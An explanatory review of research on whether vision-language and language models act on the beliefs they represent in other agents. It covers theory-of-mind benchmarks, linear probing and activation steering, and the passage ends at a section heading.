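# Do vision-language models act on the beliefs they represent in their partners, and how can this be tested?

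## What it means for a model to have a belief about a partner and to act on it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images or video frames together with text and produces text. Developers want to use VLMs in robots, coaching programs and driving assistants, where the right action often depends on what someone else has noticed. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the capacity to attribute beliefs, intentions and emotions to others and to reason about how these shape behaviour. Researchers have argued since about 2023 over whether language models have anything like this capacity. That dispute has led to the narrower question of whether, when a model carries information about what another agent believes, that information affects the action the model recommends or takes.

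In a small maze, one agent holds a lever that keeps a gate open while another, the traveller, has to walk through. If the lever-holder lets go too early, the gate shuts on the traveller and the pair fails, but holding on after the traveller has passed only loses time. The lever-holder should therefore keep holding until it sees the traveller pass. Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) built a test around this situation in the preprint *CARD*, named after their method, the Cross-Axis Routing Diagnostic. A model that observes from outside the maze looks at a few frames and answers questions about one of the agents, called the protagonist.

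Suppose the protagonist is the lever-holder and the traveller passes the gate. In the true-belief scenario, the lever is close to the gate, so the lever-holder sees the crossing, correctly believes that the traveller is through, and should let go. In the false-belief scenario, the only change is that the lever is out of sight of the gate. The lever-holder doesn't see the traveller pass, so it still believes the traveller is on its way and should keep holding. Because the traveller passes in both scenarios, a model that tracks only events at the gate will act the same way in both and get one wrong.

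The term "false belief" is slightly too strong here. In the classic test for children, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues retell in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while he is away, and Maxi comes back with a definite and mistaken belief. A lever-holder who can't see the gate may simply not know. It should hold in either case, but "belief" in this literature often means only whether an agent saw an event.

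What an agent should do also depends on more than what it saw. In one of their prompts, Majumdar and colleagues set a penalty of 2 for letting go before the traveller has passed and 1 for holding on afterwards. If *p* is the probability, given the lever-holder's evidence, that the traveller has passed, then letting go has an expected penalty of 2(1 − *p*) and holding on has an expected penalty of *p*, so letting go is better only if *p* exceeds 2/3. *p* is far above 2/3 for an agent that watched the crossing and probably below it for one that saw nothing. The second agent might still reasonably let go after a very long wait, or if the penalty for letting go too early were smaller.

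The lever-holder has a belief about the traveller, and the model may carry information about that belief. The research concerns this information. The lever-holder is the model's partner, meaning another agent whose perceptions or beliefs affect which action is right.

### Inside the model

A prompt's text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The frames enter as tokens too, each representing part of an image. The model turns every token into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then updates one layer at a time. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, so the list at the last word of a question can include information about a gate in the third frame. The numbers at a given layer and position are the model's activations. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the models that Majumdar and colleagues tested, has 28 layers with 28 heads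 each. Each head works with 128 numbers per token, so the heads in one layer work with 3,584 numbers per token in total.

One can treat such a list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers, such as raising one slightly and lowering another by twice as much. If activations lie further along some direction when the lever-holder saw the crossing than when it did not, an observer can use an activation's position along that direction to tell which kind of scenario the model is processing. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a label, such as whether an agent saw an event. Steering means adding a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how its output changes.

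At the last position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The answer to a yes-or-no question depends on the difference between two of these scores. If "yes, let go" scores 4 points below "no" and these are the only two options, "yes" has a probability of about 2 percent. An intervention that narrows the difference to 1 point raises this to about 27 percent, but a model that always writes the highest-scoring token still answers "no". A study that counts only final answers would therefore record no effect.

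### Encoded and used

None of this requires claiming that the model believes things as people do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents in a grid world, uses "belief" as an operational description of measured behaviour and internal representations, and most work in this area can be read the same way. A model may not even need to represent a partner's beliefs to predict what the partner will do. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that a model can predict another agent perfectly from a variable that only correlates with the ones the agent is considering. In the gate case, a model could predict "keeps holding" from the distance between lever and gate, without having anything that could be called a belief about a belief.

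Information is *encoded* at a given place in the model, under a given prompt, if some decoder can recover it from the activations there on cases that were not in the decoder's training data. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that a linear classifier misses.

A model *uses* encoded information for a prediction if changing the information changes the prediction in the way its content implies. In van Duijn and colleagues' example, the test is to shift Maxi's encoded belief from the blue cupboard to the green one and check whether the model now answers that he will look in the green one. In the maze, the corresponding change would be from "did not see the crossing" to "saw the crossing", which should raise the score for letting go. The prediction must change in the way the content implies because a large enough disturbance can change almost any answer. If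 pushing the encoded information in either direction makes the model answer "hold", that effect does not count as use.

Whether a model uses a piece of information also depends on which prediction is being tested. The same information can affect its answer to "did the lever-holder see it?" but not to "should it let go?". It also matters whether "prediction" means the scores the model gives to the possible answers or the answer it finally chooses. If the chosen answer's lead shrinks from 4 points to 1, the information counts as used only under the first definition, because the choice stays the same. Scores are the better standard where they are available, but many studies report only answers.

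### Why the action can come out wrong

A model may view frames in which the lever-holder watches the traveller pass, yet still recommend holding. Perhaps the model does not represent what the lever-holder saw. It may have failed to locate the lever, or it may have located the lever but not worked out that the gate is visible from there.

The model may also be able to work out what the lever-holder saw, but do so only when the question calls for it. It would then combine the positions and answer correctly when asked "did the lever-holder see the traveller pass?", but never combine them when asked "should the lever-holder let go?" An experiment can easily miss this. Majumdar and colleagues trained their probes on activations recorded while the prompt contained a statement about the protagonist, for instance that it saw the traveller crossing. Success in that setting shows that the information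 is available while the model reads a sentence about seeing, but it is weaker evidence that the information is available while the model reads a question about a lever.

The information may also be present while the model chooses an action but have no effect on the choice. Majumdar and colleagues report finding this and call it a routing failure. The cause might be a missing connection inside the network, as the phrase suggests, or the model might simply lack other knowledge it needs. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) note in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* that applying a mental state takes contextual, commonsense or causal knowledge as well as recognising the state. A model that has not learned that releasing the lever shuts the gate has little basis for connecting seeing with letting go, however well it represents the seeing.

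The information may also have an effect but be outweighed by something else. A prompt that warns of trapping the traveller, or a general tendency towards the cautious option, may put the score for "keep holding" so far ahead that the belief changes the scores but not the answer. This need not be a mistake in reasoning. With the penalties above, a model that put *p* at 0.6 would be right to hold, and the error would be in its estimate of *p*.

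| Cause of the wrong action | Is the belief encoded while the model chooses? | What changing it would do to the action | Nearest explanation in van Duijn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent it | No, and not during a belief question either | There is nothing to change | The capacity is lacking |
| The model computes it only when asked about it | No, though it is during a belief question | There is nothing to change, but supplying it might help | The capacity is present but not deployed spontaneously |
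| It is represented and has no effect | Yes | Scores stay where they are | Representations are not connected to action selection |
| Another consideration outweighs it | Yes | Scores move, the answer may not | None |

The last column comes from an October 2026 textbook by van Duijn and colleagues, which lists three candidate explanations for why models that can state what others think fail to act accordingly. These explanations match the table's rows only loosely in places. "The capacity is lacking" covers both a model that cannot represent the partner's belief and one that represents it but cannot reason from it to an action, although probes would give quite different results for the two. The list also omits cases where the represented belief favors the right action but other influences outweigh it. Researchers who use only these three explanations will tend to classify such cases as missing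 connections.

Van Duijn and colleagues see most support for the view that models do not spontaneously use their capacity for theory of mind. They report that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, the language model GPT-4-turbo played reasonably only when its instructions made it reason explicitly about other players and check its own moves. Without these steps, it made fatal errors in every trial. They suggest that models may use the capacity only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. They also report contrary evidence from a benchmark of coordination games, where models that played badly also did badly on written questions about the decisions they faced in play. This looks more like a lack of the ability than a failure to use it.

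Better performance after a prompt does not show whether the model had already encoded the relevant belief. Explicit reasoning might lead the model to compute the belief for the first time, or it might help the model use a belief it had already encoded. Saxena and colleagues' "latent competence" hypothesis holds that models have the relevant social knowledge but fail to apply it consistently, and they find that reminders and worked examples recover part of the lost performance. They caution that this recovery does not establish that the model had already encoded everything it needed, and that persistent errors do not prove it is incapable. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring the model's internal states while it is choosing.

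### Three things called action

Studies in this area use "action" for at least three kinds of output. A model can predict what an agent will do, recommend what an agent should do, or act in an environment itself.

Predicting what the protagonist will do can require a different answer from recommending what it should do when the model knows more than the protagonist. After an unseen crossing, the lever-holder will presumably keep holding, and on its own evidence it should. But the model has seen the traveller pass, so it could sensibly advise the lever-holder to let go. The correct answers in the test by Majumdar and colleagues follow the lever-holder's evidence, and several of the prompts make this explicit. Where a prompt does not, a model that recommends letting go may have represented the false belief correctly but taken "should" to mean what is best given everything the model knows.

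There is also some evidence that the same help can improve a model's predictions of behaviour and worsen its judgements of it. Saxena and colleagues tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM, a set of short stories with separate questions about what a character knows, what the character will do, and how to judge the behaviour. Adding answered examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy at predicting behaviour from 28.9 to 66.0 percent but lowered its accuracy at judging behaviour from 26.2 to 14.0 percent. Judging a completed action is somewhat different from recommending one, but these results show that accuracy at prediction cannot be used as a measure of the other abilities.

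When the model itself acts, the partner is someone it plays with or against. Riemer and colleagues define *literal* theory of mind as predicting others and *functional* theory of mind as adapting one's behaviour to them. They measure the functional kind by regret, the reward the best possible reply would have earned minus the reward the model earned. Their example is rock-paper-scissors over 100 rounds against an opponent that always makes the same move, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's move correctly 96.8 percent of the time. If it had played the best reply to its predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05 points per round. Its actual regret was 0.97, close to the 1 point per round that results from choosing at random.

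These are old models in a very simple game, but newer systems show a similar pattern in harder settings. The benchmark *EnactToM* (2026) tests how well models decide when to communicate, whom to inform and how to get things done through partners with limited options. On its hard tasks, all seven frontier models tested scored zero on the strict measure of reproducible success, but they answered 45.0 percent of questions about beliefs correctly on average. Those two figures use different scoring rules, so plain averages are a fairer comparison. On these, the model listed as Gemini-Pro got 63.3 percent on beliefs and 6.7 percent on the tasks. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from beliefs, because an agent can also fail through poor planning or a badly timed message. A model that only has to give a yes-or-no recommendation about a lever has far fewer ways to fail, but that task is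 also less like what a robot or a driving assistant would have to do.

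## What behavioural tests show, and why they cannot tell a missing belief from an unused one

A behavioural test gives a model a scenario and records only what the model writes or does. Most such tests of theory of mind compare two scores: how often a model correctly states what someone knows or believes, and how often it is right about something that follows from this, such as the person's next move. The second score is often far lower. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models given only text, so it is indirect evidence about VLMs. Of the tests below, only MOSAIC gave models images.

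### Stating what someone knows and predicting what they will do

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a text-only test built from 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of crisps has mould inside, and Mary takes it from a supermarket shelf to the till. The model answers three questions. Is Mary likely to know about the mould? Will she pay for the crisps or report them? If she paid, was that reasonable? The stories avoid words such as "see" and "believe", so the model has to work out that Mary can't see into a closed can. Language models drafted 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those in which three annotators accepted every part.

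Each question has two options, so guessing gives 50 percent. GPT-5 scored 98.5 percent on what the person knows, 64.4 percent on what the person will do and 40.0 percent on whether the behaviour was reasonable. Of the 21 models, o1-preview did best at predicting behaviour, with 84.1 percent. Llama-3.1-405B scored 97.8 percent on knowledge but 10.0 percent on whether the behaviour was reasonable. This is well below chance because the model systematically judged people like Mary as if they had known what it had read in the story.

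Saxena and colleagues repeated the test with three smaller models, also on text alone. Llama-3.1-8B recognised mental states in 99.4 percent of stories but predicted the behaviour correctly in only 28.9 percent, a gap of 70.5 points. For the same model, Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1 and 38.5 percent, a gap of about 50 points. Both gaps are large, but a difference in scoring may explain part of the difference between them. Saxena and colleagues added up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each option and chose the option with the highest total, which tends to favour short options. The original study, judging by the prompt they reproduce, had the model answer with a letter.

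The 99.4 percent also needs some caution, because every protagonist in SimpleToM is unaware of the key fact. A model that answers "no" to every question about awareness gets a perfect score without inferring anything. Some models may do roughly this. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8 percent on these questions, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1 percent. Adding matched stories in which Mary opens the can first would help. Majumdar and colleagues' maze task, Relay Chain, has this kind of pairing.

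The gap is small or reversed on some benchmarks. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories, Saxena and colleagues found gaps between −0.8 and 8.5 points. On DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes, Qwen2.5-7B scored 7.3 points higher on questions about how mental states relate and change than on questions about what they are. These benchmarks divide recognition from application differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they are evidence against a 70-point gap being a general property of language models.

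In one story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the box. GPT-4o wrongly predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. When prompted to think step by step, it gave the same answer, writing that the neighbour would put safety first "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake. GPT-4o may never have worked out what the neighbour knew, or it may have done so but been influenced more by a learned preference for cautious behaviour. The written reasoning doesn't show which happened, because such explanations can leave out what produced an answer.

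### When the prompt supplies the mental state

Models may score low on behaviour because they fail to infer the mental state unless asked. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), also a text-only test, removes the need for this inference in its second task. It uses real conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In the first task, the model reads part of a conversation and picks the best of four descriptions of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the second, it gets a written profile covering all six instead of the conversation, and picks which of four continuations fits the profile.

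The gap between the tasks, averaged over the three kinds of conversation, ranged from 15 to 87 percentage points across 14 models. DeepSeek-V3 had the widest gap, with 97.8 percent on the first task and 10.8 percent on the second. GPT-5 scored 94.6 and 15.9 percent. Gemini 3 Pro had the narrowest average gap, with 98.5 and 83.5 percent. On the emotional support conversations alone, Llama-3.1-8B had a smaller gap than Gemini 3 Pro, but only because it did badly on both tasks, with 27.1 and 16.8 percent.

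On the second task, 12 of the 14 models averaged less than the 25 percent expected from guessing, so something about the wrong options must have led the models to choose them. GPT-4o had written these options to resemble the right one closely, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that traces of its style may remain. When they replaced the wrong options with passages from unrelated conversations, GPT-4.1's score on the counselling items rose from 5.9 to 91.2 percent. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on how hard the wrong options are to rule out. The rise doesn't show that GPT-4.1 can apply mental states, because a model can solve the easier version by matching topics.

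The hard version is solvable. A professional counsellor answered all 20 sampled items correctly, and a second expert, one of the paper's authors, got 16, the same as Gemini 3 Pro. Adding Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning to the prompt also helped other models. Mistral 24B went from 5.9 to 60 percent on the counselling items, compared with 7 percent when given GPT-5's reasoning. Yadav and colleagues take this as evidence of a transferable skill. They masked the option letters, but the reasoning still described which continuations to eliminate and why, so Mistral may mostly have been taking the answer from it.

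The profile is in the prompt, so a model that fails the second task already has a description of the speaker's mind. It must be failing to understand the profile, to connect it with behaviour, or to tell four similar continuations apart. However, a model might use beliefs stated in the prompt and ignore beliefs it infers, or the reverse.

### A game for vision-language models

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested VLMs that had to act themselves. Its game, MOSAIC, takes place in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which holds a reward. The model plays both Marie, who knows where the reward is, and the participant, who must find out from what she says and does. Over ten rounds, the two take turns to move or rotate and to show a facial expression. In rounds 3, 6 and 9, the participant also asks Marie a question. At the end, the box nearer to the participant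 opens.

The prompt sets whether Marie helps or competes, and the level of her reasoning about the participant. At level 0, she acts on her own preferences without considering how the participant will interpret them. At level 1, she considers what the participant believes and tries to change it. Combining these settings gives four conditions, with 50 trials each per model. The participant should find the reward in every condition except the one where Marie competes at level 1, in which she should lure the participant to the empty box.

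The outcome score is the share of trials that end as predicted. Yan and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but a trial in which the participant reaches neither box counts as a miss, so a model that hardly moves scores close to zero. LLaVA-7B scored 0.00 in every condition for this reason. Four further measures describe how the characters behaved:

- *Trajectory alignment* runs from −1 to 1 and records whether Marie's movements pointed towards the reward.
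- *Gaze alignment* does the same for where she looked, reversing the direction when her expression was negative.
- *Facial expressivity* is the share of rounds in which she showed any expression.
- *Signal sensitivity* runs from −1 to 1 and records whether the participant's final choice followed Marie's movements and gaze.

No VLM scored reliably above 0.5 in any condition. Yan and colleagues identify two bottlenecks. Most models playing Marie did not consistently indicate either box, and when a few did, the participant ignored the signal. InternVL-14B clearly moved and looked towards the reward when Marie was helping, but its signal sensitivity stayed near zero. Only PCM-LLM, a hybrid system by the same group with a hand-built module for reasoning about other minds, overcame both bottlenecks. It scored between 0.70 and 0.92, so the game can be won.

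It is less clear how far these failures concern beliefs, because the prompt gives each character a structured belief state. This includes both characters' preferences for each box, as percentages, and the positions of everything in the room. Marie's prompt also says that the reward is in the box she prefers. The model therefore doesn't have to infer the partner's beliefs from the picture, though it does have to turn coordinates into moves such as "left forward". The picture may even make the task harder. When Yan and colleagues gave InternVL-8B a blank image instead, its trajectory alignment in the helpful level-0 condition rose from 0.04 to 0.56.

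In one trial with Qwen3-VL-8B, Marie says that the reward is in the light box. The participant acknowledges this, but its recorded preferences stay at zero and it steps towards the dark box. Yan and colleagues describe the trial as a dissociation between reasoning and action. However, the model produces speech, preference updates and moves in response to separate prompts. By their description, the prompt for a move contains the belief state and an image, while Marie's words go only into the other prompts. If the preferences did not change, the model did not have her statement when it chose the move. In that case the belief was missing, although to an observer it seemed to be present and unused.

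The paper also reports 13 models in its abstract but 16 in its introduction and conclusion. It lists 13 models, 11 of which are VLMs, and counting two fine-tuned versions brings the total to 15. All the VLMs are open models with at most about 15 billion parameters, and larger models might do considerably better. The paper has no human comparison group.

### Models that succeed by acting

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) calls classic false-belief tests "spectatorial" because the person taking them predicts events in which they have no part. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave the model a set of beliefs to bring about in characters, whereas the usual task tells a story and asks what the characters believe. The model could use text commands to send characters in and out of rooms, move objects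 and change their properties. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a file is in the office, it could let him see the file there, send him out and then move the file.

Each of the 600 tasks had up to three such goals, some of them about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80 percent and was the only one of six models to do better than the human group. The 40 people in that group had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind, and they used a click-and-drag display rather than text.

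Each task also had a question version. To pass, the model had to read a story in which the goals were met and answer every question about it correctly. The percentages below are calculated from Slater and colleagues' counts for the 440 tasks involving false beliefs. They exclude two older Claude models, which almost never succeeded by acting.

| Model | Passed by answering | Passed by acting | Tasks passed only by acting |
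|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% | 74 |

Three of the models show the familiar gap. GPT-5 does not, even though it was the weakest of the four at answering questions. On 74 tasks it brought about the right beliefs but failed the matching questions. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting. Another possible reason is that a model can choose its own route and keep the scene simple when it acts, but has to follow whatever story it is given when it answers questions. Under either explanation, a wrong answer to a question about beliefs is poor evidence that a model can't keep track of them.

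These results make it hard to argue that language models in general can state beliefs but not act on them. They don't contradict MOSAIC, which tested much smaller models and required them to coordinate movement, gaze and expression.

### Two models that no score separates

Two hypothetical models give advice about the lever-holder from the earlier maze example. When choosing an action, Model A does not represent what the lever-holder saw. Model B represents this correctly in every scenario, but the information has no effect on its choice. Both have learned that letting go too early is dangerous, and both always answer "keep holding".

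| Scenario | Right action | What A represents about the lever-holder's view | What B represents | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller passes, gate in view | Let go | Nothing | It saw the crossing | Keep holding |
| Traveller passes, gate out of view | Keep holding | Nothing | It saw no crossing | Keep holding |
| Traveller doesn't pass, gate in view | Keep holding | Nothing | It saw no crossing | Keep holding |
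| Traveller doesn't pass, gate out of view | Keep holding | Nothing | It saw no crossing | Keep holding |

Both models give the same answers, which are right in three scenarios and wrong in one, so they have the same overall accuracy, the same accuracy in each row and the same difference between any two rows. More mazes would not help, since any score calculated from identical answers must be identical. Recording probabilities would not help either if both models put 98 percent on "keep holding" every time. The two models differ only in the middle columns, which a behavioural test doesn't record.

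Asking each model a second question, whether the lever-holder saw the traveller pass, would not show whether it had worked this out while choosing. Suppose both models answer correctly in all four scenarios. Model B can answer from what it already represents, but model A can answer equally well by waiting until it is asked to work out what the lever-holder saw. Its correct answers therefore show only that it can work this out.

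Changing the order of the questions solves only part of the problem. If the belief question comes first, its answer stays in the prompt and may change the action. Asking it afterwards, or in a separate run, can't affect the action, but the model may compute the belief only when asked. The same objection applies to the 99.4 percent on SimpleToM, even setting aside the worry about a default "no", because that score comes from prompts that ask about awareness, while the 28.9 percent comes from prompts that don't.

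A model that gets the belief question wrong may lack the belief, but it may also have misread the question or be unable to put what it represents into words. GPT-5's 74 tasks are a reason for caution here, although the stories in the questions were not the scenes GPT-5 had produced.

### Does recovery after a reminder settle it?

The best behavioural reply to this argument is to change the prompt and see whether performance recovers. If reminding the model what the person knows corrects the action, perhaps the model already had that knowledge and only needed prompting to use it. Gu and colleagues introduced such a reminder, and Saxena and colleagues also used it. The model first answers the question about awareness, and the researchers then put that question and the model's answer, right or wrong, above the question about behaviour.

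With the reminder, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at predicting behaviour rose from 28.9 to 63.2 percent, closing about half of the gap. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 50.7 to 62.0 percent and GPT-oss-20B from 69.6 to 74.8 percent. In the original study, which tested larger models, GPT-4o rose from 49.5 to 82.8 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.0 to 96.9 percent.

The reminder would probably help both imaginary models. Model A would receive the information it lacked. Model B would receive a second copy in words, which it might use even though its own representation has no effect. An improvement therefore would not tell us which model we had. Neither would a failure to improve, because both models might also lack the knowledge that connects seeing the traveller pass with letting go.

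The reminder contains only the model's own answer, but the model produced that answer in response to a different prompt. This shows only that the model can compute the answer when asked, which was never in dispute for model A. Saxena and colleagues therefore caution against treating recovery as proof that the knowledge was already encoded.

Gu and colleagues point out another ambiguity, since the reminder also alerts the model that mental states may matter. They also tried a more general alert, an instruction to consider the mental states of everyone involved. With it, GPT-4o scored 47.3 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 68.9 percent, almost the same as their original scores. A general alert is evidently not enough for these models, but this doesn't show which part of the reminder helps, because the reminder both identifies the fact that matters and includes whether the person knows it. One could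 separate the two by including the awareness question without an answer, or with the wrong one. If the model predicted that Mary will report the mould after being told falsely that she *does* know about it, the content of the reminder would be having an effect. Even then, the belief would come from the prompt, so the test wouldn't show whether the model had formed one without help.

Results with step-by-step reasoning also do not show whether a model lacks a belief or fails to use it. Such reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 62.8 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 77.2 percent, while Llama-3.1-405B's fell from 58.2 to 57.2 percent.

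### What behaviour can establish

The errors that remain after a reminder are in some ways more informative than the recovery. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly about awareness in about 99 percent of stories, but with these answers as reminders it still predicted the wrong behaviour in 36.8 percent of stories. In nearly all of those cases, the prompt correctly stated what the person knew. Saxena and colleagues found something similar when they added a table of correct mental states to the DynToM prompts. Llama's overall accuracy rose from 19.7 to only 22.0 percent, and Qwen's from 35.7 to 42.2 percent. For these models and tasks, missing information about mental states does not explain all the errors.

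Random guessing is a poor explanation for scores well below chance, like Llama-3.1-405B's 10 percent on judgement. Such scores show that the model systematically favours the wrong answer. In SimpleToM, this is the answer that would make sense if the person knew everything in the story. The pattern fits equally well with a model that doesn't represent the person's ignorance and with one that represents it but gives more weight to the danger in the story.

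When researchers can read the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, those probabilities are also evidence. If a model always answers "keep holding" but gives that answer a lower probability when the gate is in view, some difference between the two scenarios affects how it chooses. That difference might be the lever-holder's belief, or just the position of the lever.

Success rules out more than failure does. A model that recommends letting go only when the lever-holder has seen the traveller pass, across many layouts and wordings, cannot be either model A or model B. It must have some information that varies with what the lever-holder saw, and that information must affect the recommendation. The test can't show whether the information amounts to a belief. The model could give the same recommendations using a shortcut, such as the distance between lever and gate, unless the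 layouts are chosen so that distance and visibility vary independently.

GPT-5's results support a limited conclusion of this kind. It succeeded on about 80 percent of the tasks, so it must have used information about who would witness what to choose its actions, since random moves would hardly ever produce several specified beliefs at once. Slater and colleagues do not rule out shortcuts, such as sending a character out before moving an object, but even that shortcut requires keeping track of who is in the room. On the tasks it failed, GPT-5 may have lost track of a belief, or it may have tracked every belief correctly and planned badly.

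## Probing and steering beliefs within one kind of question

Researchers could distinguish models A and B, which always give the same answers, by recording their activations. They look for represented beliefs with linear probes, then steer the model along the directions the probes find. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) developed this procedure for beliefs using two text-only models. They took the steering step from earlier work on making language models more truthful.

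### From a story to a direction

Zhu and colleagues used BigToM, a set of short stories that each come in two versions. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in the true-belief version but not in the false-belief version. The researchers added one of two statements to each version and gave each combination two labels, one for whether the statement matches the protagonist's belief and one for whether it matches the facts.

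| Row | Version | Statement: the pitcher contains... | Matches Noor's belief? | Matches the facts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noor sees the swap | almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Noor sees the swap | oat milk | No | No |
| 3 | Noor doesn't see it | almond milk | No | Yes |
| 4 | Noor doesn't see it | oat milk | Yes | No |

The model reads the story and the statement without any question or instruction. At the last token, the researchers record the output of every attention head. Mistral-7B, one of their two models, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers, so every example yields 1,024 lists of 128 numbers. For each head, they fit a logistic regression:

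*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), with *z* = *w* · *x* + *b*

*x* is the head's list of numbers, *w* holds one weight for each of them, *b* is a constant, and *q* is the estimated probability that the statement matches the belief in question. The researchers fit each probe by choosing *w* and *b* to minimise the average of −[*y* log *q* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *q*)], where *y* is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This loss is largest for confident mistakes. They then rank the heads by how well their probes do on examples outside the training data.

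To steer, they take the *K* best heads (16 for Mistral) and change the output of each one while the model answers a question:

*x*′ = *x* + *α s θ*

The direction *θ* comes from the probe's weights, *s* is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and *α* sets the strength of the change. The rest of the model then runs as usual on the changed activations.

Suppose a head outputs only two numbers, (0.5, 0.2), and its probe has weights (3, −4) and *b* = 0. Then *z* = 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and *q* is about 0.67. Scaling the weights to length 1 gives the steering direction, (0.6, −0.8). If *s* is 0.1 and *α* is 5, steering adds (0.3, −0.4), which gives (0.8, −0.2). Now *z* is 3.2 and *q* is about 0.96. The probe's output had to rise because steering moved the activation in the direction of the probe's weights. The experiment is meant to test whether the model's answer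 also changes.

### What probes recover

Probes could predict the onlooker's label from many of Mistral's attention heads. The best head averaged 97.8 percent accuracy over 100 random splits of the data. For the protagonist's label, probes on most heads did no better than guessing. Zhu and colleagues report that a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent on this label, but the best head averaged 78.3 percent over the 100 splits.

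The protagonist's label is harder to decode with a linear probe than the onlooker's. A statement matches Noor's belief if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she didn't. If a head carried these two facts separately, a linear probe could add up evidence from both but couldn't express a "both or neither" rule, so it could get at most three of the four rows right, or 75 percent. The best head scores only slightly above this. Zhu and colleagues report that their ten best heads exceeded 75 percent by a statistically significant margin, but the 100 splits reuse the same stories, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

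The model may therefore represent the swap and Noor's view of it without having combined them. A probe with a hidden layer had higher accuracy overall, but some of that gain may come from the probe combining facts that the model had not combined.

*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) extended the probing to 12 text-only models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, using the full activations at each layer instead of single heads. Probes recovered the onlooker's label with 95 percent accuracy even from the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. Accuracy on the protagonist's label generally rose with model size, to about 80 percent for Llama-2-13B but only about 60 percent for Pythia-12B. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B for chat raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points.

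A probe on a large model has many weights, so it might succeed by fitting accidental patterns in the data. To check this, Bortoletto and colleagues retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to chance. They also compressed the activations to a few dimensions, which preserved most of the accuracy on the real labels. They conclude that the probes capture structured representations of belief rather than spurious correlations.

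Shuffled labels provide only limited evidence that a probe detects belief. Any probe will score about 50 percent on new examples with random labels, because there is nothing to predict. The control is more useful when researchers select the best of many probes. If 1,000 independent, useless probes are each tested on 100 held-out examples, the best will probably score around 66 percent by luck, and shuffled labels would reveal this. But the control can't detect when the belief labels correlate with something else, such as the truth of the statement or the word "not". A probe that responds to one of these instead of belief would also do well on real labels and fall to chance on shuffled ones.

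Bortoletto and colleagues' tests with altered prompts give more reason for caution. Accuracy on the protagonist's label generally fell when they put ten random tokens before the statement or added a second statement from an unrelated story. It also fell when they specified that the statement referred to the end of the story, which they had expected to help. It rose when the story stated Noor's initial belief. Accuracy on the onlooker's label stayed at around 95 percent or higher throughout. So a probe's success with one wording is weak evidence that the model encodes a partner's belief with another, and a question about what to do changes the prompt much more than ten random tokens do.

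### Steering answers about beliefs

Without steering, Mistral chose the right belief in 95 percent of true-belief stories but only 33 percent of false-belief stories. It usually answered as if the protagonist knew the facts, even when they didn't. Zhu and colleagues tried steering in several directions to correct this. Steering towards "matches the protagonist's belief" did not help, with false-belief accuracy at 30 percent. Steering away from "matches the facts" raised accuracy on these stories from 33 to 49 percent.

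The largest effect came from a joint probe, which sorts each example into one of the table's four rows. Steering along its direction for row 4, where the statement matches the belief but not the facts, raised false-belief accuracy to 66 percent but lowered true-belief accuracy to 85 percent. Steering along random directions in equally informative heads left false-belief accuracy at 33 percent. Steering along the row-4 direction barely changed Mistral's scores on general knowledge and grammar tests, so it did not simply disrupt the model.

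The average of Mistral's two scores rose from 64 to 75.5 percent, and the share of stories it got right in both versions rose from 31 to 58 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. If the model had only come to prefer outdated beliefs in every story, its false-belief score would have risen and its other score would have fallen by a similar amount, so the average would have changed little.

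The researchers used the same directions and strength in every story, so the intervention gave the model no information about whether Noor saw the swap. If the model became better at distinguishing the two versions, it must have used information it already had. At least some of its failures on belief questions therefore occurred because this information had too little influence on its answers.

### Do belief directions change answers about actions?

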